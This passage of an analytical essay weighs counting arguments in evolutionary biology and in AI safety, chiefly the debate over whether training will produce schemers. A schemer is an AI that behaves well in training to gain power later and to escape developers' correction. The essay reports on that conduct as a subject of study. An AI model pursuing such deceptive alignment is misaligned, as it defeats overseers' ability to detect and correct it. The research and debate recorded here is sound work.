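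Weighting all sequences equally matched nature surprisingly well, whereas giving every shape the same weight failed badly. RNAs 55 letters long have about 4 trillion possible shapes. About 0.1% of those shapes account for roughly three quarters of all sequences and about three quarters of the natural RNAs. Another test is the number of stacks, which are unbroken runs of paired letters. Shapes drawn uniformly would have about ten stacks on average. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA enzyme common throughout life, has three, close to the most likely number for a random sequence.

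Dingle and colleagues also examined 214 natural structures that other researchers had determined by experiment. Most had about as many stacks as random sequences do, which suggests that the match didn't come from the software used to fold both the natural and the random sequences. The match also held among molecules whose shape is known to matter to the organism, so a lack of selection on shape doesn't seem to explain it. Selection did have a small effect: natural RNAs have slightly more paired letters than random ones, which probably makes them more stable.

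Dingle and colleagues conclude that shapes good enough for life are easy to find, and present this as direct evidence against Salisbury. I think it resolves much of his worry, because it shows that evolution didn't have to search through trillions of shapes to find useful ones. But part of the worry remains, because a working RNA molecule also needs the right bases in certain places, which makes working sequences rarer than sequences with a suitable shape.

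Schaper and Louis had earlier worked out how this bias affects an evolving population. Suppose a population has M new mutations in each generation, and a fraction φ of them produce a certain shape. The shape then arises M × φ times per generation on average, and the median wait is about 0.69/(M × φ) generations. If one shape is a billion times less likely than another, it takes about a billion times as long to appear.

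Schaper and Louis simulated populations of 20-letter RNA that started with one common shape. The shapes that mutation favoured most appeared within about 1,000 generations. After 2 billion generations, over 42% of the shapes that a single mutation from the starting shape could produce had not appeared, and they estimate that finding them all would take more than 10 trillion generations. The number of sequences with a given shape was only a rough guide to how often mutation produced it. Another 2,580 shapes were more than one mutation away from the starting shape, though some of them were common in the space as a whole.

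Natural selection can't correct for this if the best form never appears. In a smaller simulation with 12-letter RNA, two shapes were fitter than the starting shape, but mutations produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper and Louis call this "the arrival of the frequent".

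*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) simulated evolution with genomes that described square tiles and which of their sides stick together. The tiles assembled themselves into larger shapes. Every shape made of 16 tiles had the same fitness, so selection didn't favor any of them over the others. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, 17 have the highest degrees of symmetry. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations, roughly 230,000 times their share of the design space.

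A symmetrical shape repeats its parts, so it needs fewer instructions, which leaves more of the genome free to vary without changing the shape. Johnston and colleagues compare this to monkeys typing on a keyboard with M keys. The chance that they type a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if the string is 010101... and a computer runs whatever they type, they can produce it by typing a 21-character program, which has probability 1/M²¹.

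Real proteins often join into complexes. In a database of 34,287 complexes, those with six parts are also far more symmetrical than most possible six-part arrangements. Johnston and colleagues attribute this mainly to biased variation. Their simulation shows that symmetry can become common without giving any advantage, but it can't rule out that symmetry is also useful to real proteins. They acknowledge that the very close numerical match between tiles and proteins is probably partly luck.

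It is much less clear how far this extends to whole organisms. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found a similar bias toward simple forms in Dawkins's biomorphs, computer drawings that grow by simple rules. It says that evidence from real developing organisms will probably be harder to get. *From genotypes to organisms* leaves open whether the properties of sequence spaces can predict the forms of organisms.

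For molecules, the bias provides some of the evidence that was missing when Dennett and Gould disagreed about replaying the history of life. A second run would almost certainly produce different sequences, because so many are possible, but Dingle and colleagues expect it to produce a very similar set of RNA shapes. The size of the space can therefore make it unlikely that sequences repeat without making it unlikely that forms do. Ard Louis, who worked on all three studies, wrote about the general problem in *Contingency, convergence and hyper-astronomical numbers in biological evolution* (2016).

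### No free lunch

In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, argued that natural selection can do no better than blind search. He based this argument on the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about the average performance of search algorithms over all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready had proved the theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* and developed it in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

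The eight three-digit binary strings show why the theorem is true. Suppose each string either works or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible fitness functions (rules that assign a fitness to every design), all weighted equally. The first string a method tries works in half of the 256 cases. Whatever the result, any other string works in half of the cases consistent with that result, and so on. A method that never repeats a string therefore finds a working one within three tries in 224 of the 256 cases, or 7/8. A clever method can't do better, because the results for the strings it has tried don't help predict the results for the rest.

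Similarly, giving equal weight to every one of Carnap's strings of digits made it impossible to learn from experience. In biology, equal weight on every fitness function implies that a genome one letter away from a healthy mouse's is no more likely to work than a random string of letters.

The mathematician Olle Häggström focused on the model's assumptions. His paper *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) accepts the theorem but concludes that Dembski's use of it is irrelevant to evolutionary biology. When Dembski and Robert Marks defended the argument, Häggström wrote a second reply, which The Panda's Thumb announced in *Häggström* (2007) under the heading "Uniform distribution is a model assumption". Assuming a uniform distribution requires evidence from the system being modelled, and the assumption conflicts with what biologists observe. In RNA chains of 55 letters, for example,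 a mutated copy is about 10¹² times as likely as a random sequence to have the original's shape.

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Bernoulli's Principle of Insufficient Reason and Conservation of Information in Computer Search*, justify the uniform distribution by the principle of insufficient reason, an older name for the principle of indifference. They apply it "in the absence of all prior knowledge" about the target and the structure of the space, but biologists have such knowledge. Even someone without it would have to explain why indifference should apply to fitness functions and not, say, to how strongly the fitness of neighbouring genomes is related.

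Equal weights are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. According to *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions* (2004), all methods have the same average performance over a set of functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's fitness values among the designs always gives a function in the set. A set that contains only functions where similar designs tend to have similar fitness is not closed under permutation, because shuffling can produce functions without that tendency. Only a negligible share of all sets are closed under permutation, but the evidence from mutations is a much better reason to conclude that the set of problems evolution faces is not, since relying on that share alone would be another counting argument.

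Even random search can work under the theorem. The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) points out that it is quite effective under Dembski's assumption. For example, 300 random tries have about a 95% chance of including a design from the best 1%, however large the space is. But this helps evolution little if only one genome in 10⁶⁴ is viable, because nearly all of the best 1% would still be inviable.

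TalkOrigins' *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates* also describes Dembski's fallback argument that even if complex organisms did evolve, a designer must have fine-tuned the fitness function or supplied the necessary information at the start. Similar genomes do tend to have similar fitness, but part of the reason is ordinary chemistry. Replacing one amino acid with a similar one usually leaves most of the forces that fold a protein unchanged. Asking why chemistry is like that leads to a fine-tuning argument about the laws of nature, which needs a probability measure that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't supply.

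## Counting the possible goals of an AI system

Biologists can check counting arguments about genomes against measurements of mutation. People who argue about scheming know much less about the process that would produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Developers train a neural network mostly by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's adjustable numbers, each in a direction that should improve its score. This tends to produce good behaviour during training, but a schemer would behave well too, so developers can't tell from a high score whether they have one. The premise of the counting argument is that far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it behave well honestly, and the conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer.

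### One Christ and many Pascals

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a well-known version of the argument in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumes that training is so varied that an AI can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He then asks why such an AI would do what they want, and borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. In the analogy, God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about doing whatever it says. Blaise Pascal follows it because he expects punishment if he doesn't.

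Hubinger counts only one Christ, since there is only one way to have exactly God's values. He counts several Luthers, who might, for example, rely on different copies of the Bible. But a Pascal can care about anything long-term, so there are a huge number of Pascals. A schemer is the AI equivalent of a Pascal. It might want gold coins, stamps or paperclips, and whichever it wanted, it would behave well in training so that it could pursue them later.

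The talk also puts the argument in terms of simplicity, treating an AI as a model of the world, a procedure for finding plans, and a goal. Christs, Luthers and Pascals all need a good model and a good procedure, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the goal. A Christ needs a full description of what the developers want. A Luther needs a reliable way to find out what they want, which can also be complicated. A Pascal needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, however complicated the developers' wishes are.

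Pascals are at one disadvantage because they take extra steps to work out that good behaviour serves their goal. Hubinger sees only a little hope in this, because selecting for the smallest network that fits the data tends to produce one that does badly on new data. He concludes in the talk that gradient descent probably favours schemers by default, and that developers start some number of "bits underwater", where each bit doubles the odds against an honest AI. At 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, and Hubinger thinks fairly simple methods might make up the difference. At 10,000 bits, they are about 10^3,010 to 1, and developers might have to redesign training completely. Hubinger doesn't know which figure is closer.

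Another argument in the talk doesn't depend on counting. Early in training, a network may have a goal that only roughly matches what its developers want. Once the network has learned what they want, gradient descent could correct the goal bit by bit or make the existing goal long-term, which would immediately give the network a reason to behave perfectly. Hubinger thinks the second change is shorter and easier. He may be wrong, but this is a claim about how easily training can reach a goal from a particular starting point.

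### The strict argument and the hazy one

*Scheming AIs*, published the following year, gives a more careful version. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. Carlsmith considers four kinds of AI that would get a high reward:

- an AI that wants to collect gold coins during the episode
- an AI that wants something else that nearly always goes along with collecting them
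- an AI that wants the reward itself
- a schemer.

The three kinds of non-schemer need fairly specific goals to get a high reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, as long as scheming is a good way to get them. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that get a high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

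This version has an answer to Carlsmith's own example of the car parts. On this version, training can find the rare AIs that perform well, just as builders can find the rare arrangements of parts that are cars, but most of those AIs are schemers.

Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument and doesn't rely on it. The inference works if training is about equally likely to select any individual high-reward AI. One could also argue that training favors some of them but that we don't know which, so we should treat them as equally likely. But training may favor a whole class, such as AIs that don't spend effort on scheming. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob will eat when we don't know which cuisine he likes. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he might prefer Mexican food.

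With exactly ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, the chance that Bob eats Chinese food is 10/11 if he is equally likely to choose any restaurant. It is 1/2 if he cares only about the cuisine and we have no idea which of the two he prefers. If he cares about both the cuisine and the particular restaurant, the answer is probably somewhere in between, so the number of restaurants matters but doesn't determine the probability.

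Training may also be able to overcome a very large difference in counts. Carlsmith gives a made-up example with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't. If one step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, a preference for non-schemers equivalent to 100 extra steps would cancel the difference. That could be a small part of training, which may take more than a million steps for a very large network. But training might not push against scheming at all.

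The argument that actually persuades Carlsmith is a *hazy* one. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up as a schemer and still get a high reward, so unless we have a strong reason to think that training will avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways still matters here. Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that an AI behaves well because it wants the staff who developed it to get pay rises, since that requires one peculiar goal. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like a better way to separate its parts.

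Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25%. It applies to an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, if developers train it with standard methods on varied, long tasks. The estimate is a judgment that also takes account of reasons against scheming. For example, training might keep changing a schemer's goals despite its good behaviour, so scheming would do little to protect them. Carlsmith doesn't derive the estimate by giving the four kinds of AI equal weight, although that would also give schemers 25%. Merging two of the other kinds would raise the equal-weight figure to a third.

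### Many reasons to paint a barn red

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a broader claim about unintended goals of every kind. One page explains why an AI would pursue goals its developers didn't train it to pursue: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI that has learned to paint your barn red might like smooth arm movements, bright colours or your approval, and would most likely have a mixture of such preferences. These all lead to a red barn in training, but could lead to very different behaviour if the AI were much smarter or had more control over its surroundings.

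The barn example establishes that good behaviour in training is compatible with many motives. It doesn't tell us which motives are likely. For that, the page relies more on human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but did not make most of us want as many children as possible. Sperm and egg banks don't have queues around the block. The page also describes an online poll that offered people a strange deal: for a dollar, a million children would be born with one of their chromosomes. Genetically, this is equivalent to having nearly 22,000 children, but about half of more than 1,500 respondents refused. (The page advises readers not to take the poll too seriously, and some people may have refused because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".)

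Evolution is better evidence than a list of possible motives because it produced real minds. But it is a single case, and its relevance depends on how closely it resembles neural network training, which Barnett and colleagues dispute.

### An argument that networks can't learn to add

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes the strict argument by parodying it. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new problems, whereas one that overfits, fitting its training examples but failing on new ones, can do almost anything on the new ones. The parody's conclusion is that there are "more" networks that overfit, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

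Belrose and Pope apply this to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums to every pair, whether right or wrong, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions. The training data had 992 pairs. A function that gets all of those right can still give any answer to each of the other 99,999,008, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the data perfectly.

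A function drawn uniformly at random from this set would have a one in 19,999 chance of answering any particular new problem correctly. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions with more than 50% accuracy on new problems is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Using logarithms, it can be roughly estimated at one in 10^185,000,000. But networks trained on this task learn to solve new problems. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse on new data, since they can represent more functions and most of those are bad. In practice, wider networks usually do better.

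Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but do badly on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and the networks got nearly all the training examples right but less than 53% of the new ones, on a task where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training found networks that got 98.5% of new examples right, even though there were bad networks close to them.

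The parody is very effective against the strict argument because it has the same form and a much more precise count than any count of goals, yet its conclusion is false. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, since there also seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit and still do well in training. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

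Belrose and Pope's reply to the hazy argument is less convincing. Before anyone knew how large networks behaved, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously, as textbooks did. Testing networks on new examples then gave researchers reason to worry less. But a schemer would pass ordinary tests of this kind, so passing them is much weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting. Refuting an argument for scheming also isn't enough to get the probability of scheming down to 0.1%. Belrose and Pope need their further claims about what training favours, such as that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

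### Does an AI have a goal to count?

A defender could answer that the parody counts behaviours, while the original argument counts goals. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, Huemer's rule would allow indifference about goals but not about behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that this requires something like a "goal slot", whose contents we could replace without changing the rest of the AI. They call the view that goals are basic *goal realism*. They favour *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many habits for different circumstances and a "goal" is just a convenient way for people to describe the resulting behaviour.

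One reason for their view is efficiency. A planner that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information that its current goal doesn't require. A network can usually do better by specializing, so we shouldn't expect training to keep the goal separate from everything else.

They also argue that we may learn little about what a system does from finding an explicit goal inside it. In their example, a hospital's language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier chooses the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more proposals, the system would find plans that exploit mistakes in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than blackmail the hospital's managers to avoid lawsuits. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the word "goal". But the classifier recognizes only features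 of past plans, and a system that predicted the consequences of its plans in detail might behave quite differently.

Several commenters on the essay thought reductionism went too far. One pointed out that we could describe a chess program by listing its move in every position, but "it is trying to win" is much shorter and predicts moves in positions we have never seen. Another noted that people seem to have internal goals and sometimes scheme, although nobody has found a separate component for goals in the human brain.

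Goal reductionism also doesn't rule out scheming. Belrose and Pope say in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. A reductionist can therefore describe a schemer as an AI that behaves well while its developers can correct it and tries to take power once they can't. The practical question is then how trained AIs behave in situations outside their training.

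Belrose and Pope's discussion of frogs runs into the same difficulty. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution needs only frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. In reply, a commenter cited South Korea's fertility rate of 0.78 children per woman. Desires similar to our ancestors' lead to far fewer children in our environment than they did in theirs. This supports the worry about unfamiliar situations, though we can't infer from it how often trained AIs will go wrong in them.

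### Functions and parameterizations

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, gave a narrower diagnosis. In his view, both arguments mistakenly count functions when they should count *parameterizations*. A parameterization is one complete setting of a network's adjustable numbers, and many parameterizations can compute the same function.

Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, a and b, each 0 or 1, and multiplies its input by both. The output equals the input if a and b are both 1, and is always 0 in the other three cases. Weighting the two possible functions equally gives each a weight of 1/2, but weighting the four settings of a and b equally gives the function that always outputs 0 a weight of 3/4. Weighting RNA shapes equally similarly differs from weighting RNA sequences equally, because more sequences fold into some shapes than into others.

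On this view, predicting scheming by counting requires estimating how much of the space of parameterizations leads to it. Turner thinks this is far harder than listing goals and that nobody has done it, but doesn't conclude that scheming is impossible. The memo with this diagnosis also excludes AIs that developers deliberately train to pursue goals autonomously, and this exclusion matters more now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

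In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake but denied ever having meant to do it. Hubinger said that we should count algorithms or parameterizations instead, and that such a count predicts that networks will generalize well. Hubinger's example was a set of points that lie on a straight line. There are many ways to memorize the points, because a program that memorizes them can give any answers elsewhere. But there are also an enormous number of programs that compute the line, even though it is a single function, because we can take the shortest such program and add any comments we like.

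Suppose, for example, that every program has exactly 1,000 bits and the computer ignores whatever follows the end of the instructions. If describing the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so at least 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute it. If a program that memorizes the points needs 500 bits to store them, at most 2⁵⁰⁰ programs do so. Those programs could all give different answers elsewhere, so functions that memorize the points could outnumber the line by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1. But programs that compute the line would still outnumber programs that memorize the points by at least 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1.

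In the more general version, programs can have any length, and a fair coin toss determines each bit. Each n-bit program then has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so simple programs, which are short, get the most weight. Hubinger concluded that the parody discredits only one badly chosen way of counting.

Belrose objected that this weighting is not indifference, because it strongly favors short programs. Hubinger answered that this follows from treating each bit as a fair coin toss. Both are right about the mathematics, but treating each bit as a coin toss is itself an assumption about the process. Belrose's better objection was that gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a network of fixed size rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replied that fixing the size of the programs is easy and that the formalism was only a convenience. That deals with the length, but it doesn't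 establish that networks resemble random programs in the ways that matter for scheming.

Turner doubted that Hubinger's earlier argument had been about parameterizations, since the talk counted only one Christ. Reordering ten interchangeable units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so even a single function would have millions of parameterizations (10! = 3,628,800). Hubinger said that the talk was a high-level explanation. When someone had asked after the talk whether "model space" meant behaviours or parameters, Hubinger had answered that the two don't quite match one to one but that it was "pretty close". This suggests that the distinction wasn't very important to the argument at the time, although the talk repeatedly discussed simplicity and the number of bits needed to specify a goal.

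### Counting and simplicity

A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay first rated it +9, mainly for the parody, then lowered the rating to +1 because of a comment by Steven Byrnes. A reply to the reviewer, apparently that comment, argues that counting and simplicity are two views of the same prior. In terms of counting, there are many sentences like "The goal is aardvark" or "The goal is abacus" and only one "The goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program stops at "The goal is", whatever random bits come next in its memory become the goal, so a long list of possible goals and a short instruction with many unused bits describe the same thing.

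Byrnes also explains why overfitting might be a poor comparison for scheming. The reader had mentioned an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, even though an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the new examples. Byrnes replies that this AI was far too simple to scheme. An AI that understands its training and wants something else in the long run will collect the coin wherever the developers put it, so every long-term goal is compatible with every example.

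This is the strongest reply to the parody, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the AI already has a long-term goal and can scheme well. Byrnes accepts that assumption for the powerful AI systems under discussion, but agrees that without it, counting goals gives negligible evidence of doom. Byrnes also grants that scheming takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against scheming, though possibly very little. The reader admitted assuming that neural networks are strongly biased toward speed as well as toward short descriptions.

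If counting and simplicity are equivalent, the strength of the argument depends on how much simpler a schemer's goal can be. Carlsmith suspects that the difference is tiny. Whatever its goal is, an AI needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its training, so it only needs a way to point to the concept it pursues. If it has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer whose goal needed no label would save only 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

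The same 50 bits would be decisive in Hubinger's framework, favouring the schemer by about 10¹⁵ to 1 if each bit halves the probability. The conclusions differ because Carlsmith mainly considers whether a simple goal frees parameters that the AI can use to score higher, while Hubinger assumes that training favours simple algorithms even when they score no higher. Freeing 50 parameters would make almost no difference to the score. Whether 50 bits is a lot therefore depends on which networks gradient descent tends to produce when several perform equally well.

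A very strong preference for simplicity would also imply that if maximizing hydrogen happened to be the simplest long-term goal, an AI whose training was all about gold coins should end up trying to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith points out this prediction and is sceptical of it. And if goals that were prominent in training are simpler for the AI to adopt, the developers' intended goal also gains an advantage, because it was more prominent than most.

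### What the count contributes

A reviewer of the essay asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. Counting works for a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance. But suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all guesses about its probability of heads are wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is within a few percentage points of 60%. The number of wrong guesses doesn't matter, because most of them are very improbable given the tosses.

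Another commenter replied that we can still count possibilities, as long as we weight them by their probabilities. That is correct, but the forecast is then only as good as the probabilities. The commenter also claimed that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable measure. If somebody could establish this, it would be a much stronger argument than a count under one measure.

In the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety*, the commenter who thought friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space applied this to the parameters of an enormous language model. The commenter claimed that only a vanishing fraction of the settings that would give a superintelligent AI would give a friendly one. The post's author found this a more reasonable starting point than counting abstract goals. But training data can lead to very rare results. In the addition example, 992 problems were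 enough for gradient descent to find functions that are extremely rare among those that fit the problems. We can't tell from the fraction of friendly settings whether human data and feedback can do the same for friendly goals.

The two sides now agree on much. Hubinger accepts that we should never count functions, and says that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to count effectively there. He doesn't claim to have an airtight mathematical argument that scheming is likely. Turner accepts that the volume of parameter space is relevant to what training will find. Belrose still rejects indifference in general, but takes arguments about parameters more seriously than arguments about abstract programs.

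Hubinger and Belrose still disagree about what to believe in the meantime. Hubinger thinks the basic style of reasoning is sound and expects schemers by default in sufficiently capable systems, though not in AIs that have only learned to predict text. Belrose replies that "more parameterizations lead to scheming than to honest behaviour" is an empirical claim that could easily be false, so it can't serve as a default. Belrose also wouldn't call the corrected version a counting argument, because it would use the actual distribution from which developers draw a network's starting values instead of assuming equal probabilities. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said it would be very good news if the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus. Both Carlsmith and Hubinger consider experiments more promising than further theory.

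## How training samples neural networks

By the end of the dispute over scheming, Hubinger, Turner and Belrose agreed that arguments about goals depend on what share of a network's parameter settings leads to each behaviour. Researchers can measure this share for small networks. Their results explain why the parody's conclusion about overfitting was false, but provide much less information about goals.

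### Two probabilities in place of a count

Developers start a network with random parameters, usually drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. P(f) is the probability that a network with such parameters computes the function f. In the tiny network that multiplied its input by a and b, where each was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the function that always outputs 0 has P(f) = 3/4, and the function that copies its input has P(f) = 1/4.

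Now add some training data, S. Suppose we keep drawing random networks and throw away every one that gets a training example wrong. For any function f that fits the data, the probability that a surviving network computes it is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The B stands for Bayes, since this is Bayes's theorem with P(f) as the prior.

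Real training starts from one random setting of the network's parameters and improves it step by step with an optimiser, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. P_OPT(f | S) is the probability that this process, run on the training set S, ends at the function f.

P_B and P_OPT can differ. If the only training example for the tiny network is that 0 should give 0, both functions fit, so P_B is still 3/4 for the function that always outputs 0. But an optimiser that starts with a = b = 1 and stops as soon as the network fits the data will stop immediately and never return that function. Only an experiment can show how much the two probabilities differ for real networks.

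### Random networks prefer simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated P(f) for a small network with seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion random settings and counted how often each function came up.

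Some functions came up repeatedly in the 10 billion draws. If every function had the same probability, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89 × r), so the most common one came up in about 1% of draws. If this pattern continues down to the rarest functions, which no sample could reach, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

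Far more parameter settings compute some functions than others, much as in the studies of RNA folding that Ard Louis had also worked on. The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression program can greatly shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution made very little difference. The bias helps only if the function to be learned is also simple, and the network did badly on complicated functions.

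To get from random networks to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD picks roughly evenly among the parameter settings that fit the data. This is again the premise that every design is equally likely, applied to parameter settings instead of functions, but this version has been tested.

### Training compared with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Each network learned from 10,000 images until it got them all right, and then labelled 100 new ones. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same 100 labels, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data. More than half of these made between 47 and 53 mistakes on the new images. Only about one in 10²⁵ made three or fewer.

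They trained a million such networks from different random starts. They couldn't estimate P_B by drawing random networks, because practically none would label 10,000 images correctly. Instead, they calculated it with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

| How the function is picked, given that it fits the training data | Average mistakes on 100 new images |
|---|---|
| Equal weight on every function | 50 |
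| Random parameters (P_B) | 1.61 |
| Training with SGD (P_OPT) | 1.88 |

Random sampling and SGD agreed on individual functions as well as on averages. The same few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰, held 90% of the probability under both methods, and their two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for pictures of clothes, film reviews and radar data, and for several other optimisers.

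The parody about overfitting goes wrong because nearly all the probability is on good functions, even though most functions that fit the data are bad. Most of this bias toward good functions is there before training starts. A uniform measure over parameters is a good guide to training, but one over functions is a poor guide. Indifference doesn't determine which to use, and researchers found out by training a million networks.

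The comparison is limited because a million runs are too few to estimate the probability of one-in-a-billion outcomes. For functions with many mistakes, Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern. They also found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and its settings.

In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues sampled neural networks at random, on tasks easy enough for this to work. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes their "Guess & Check" method, which draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

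Chiang and colleagues credited the loss landscape, which is how a network's error varies with its parameters, but *Neural Redshift* (2024) credits the architecture. The result held when the networks' errors were scored differently, but disappeared when an "unbiased learner" replaced the ordinary network. So drawing parameters uniformly works well only in an architecture where simple functions occupy most of the parameter space.

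### Turning the bias down

The early studies could do little to weaken the bias towards simple functions, so it was hard to rule out that something else made the networks generalize. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this bias by using larger initial weights in networks whose neurons use a certain S-shaped function.

They went back to functions with seven inputs, trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked uniformly among these did no better than chance. Networks with small initial weights did well when the target function was simple, and networks with large initial weights did much worse. On very complicated targets they all did badly. (The no-free-lunch theorems imply that the three learners are equally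 bad on average over all targets.)

The network with large initial weights was still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This wasn't enough to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity get about the same total probability. That is roughly what happened with small initial weights. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K), and functions of complexity 128 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 28. We therefore need to know how strongly training favors simple solutions compared with how quickly the number of functions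 grows with complexity.

Under the 2⁻ᴷ rule, 50 extra bits make a function about 10¹⁵ times less likely, and Hubinger's framework assumes the same ratio for goals. But K here is the description length of a list of 128 outputs, so it would be a big step to conclude that a language model is that much less likely to learn a goal whose description is 50 bits longer. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias of random networks.

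### Bad networks close by

Ordinary training passes very close to bad networks without ending at one. The experiment with deliberately bad networks that Belrose and Pope cited comes from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019). The task was to separate red and blue dots arranged in a spiral. Huang and colleagues "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the training score that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. They started this poisoned training from many points along the path of an ordinary training run and found a bad network near every starting point. The bad networks scored below 53% on new dots, while the network at the end of the ordinary run scored 98.5%.

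They repeated this with photographs of house numbers. Two networks with the same architecture and initial weights both got every training image right, but the ordinary one got 97.1% of new images right and the poisoned one got 28.2%.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference by volume. They moved away from each network in random directions until its error on the training data passed a threshold. They could move further from good networks before this happened. Volume in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of distance, so small differences in distance become enormous differences in volume. With a million parameters, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has more than 10^4,300 times the volume. In the house-number experiment, the regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

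Architecture matters here too. On another set of images, a linear model and a neural network with similar numbers of parameters both fit all the training images, but the linear model got 49% of new images right and the neural network got 92%. The choice of optimizer mattered less. Huang and colleagues tried 13, including two that don't use gradients, and the networks trained with each one generalized far better than the linear model.

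The poisoned networks prove that a network can represent bad solutions and that training can find them if someone changes what it rewards. They are not evidence that ordinary training might find them by accident.

### The chance of drawing a language model

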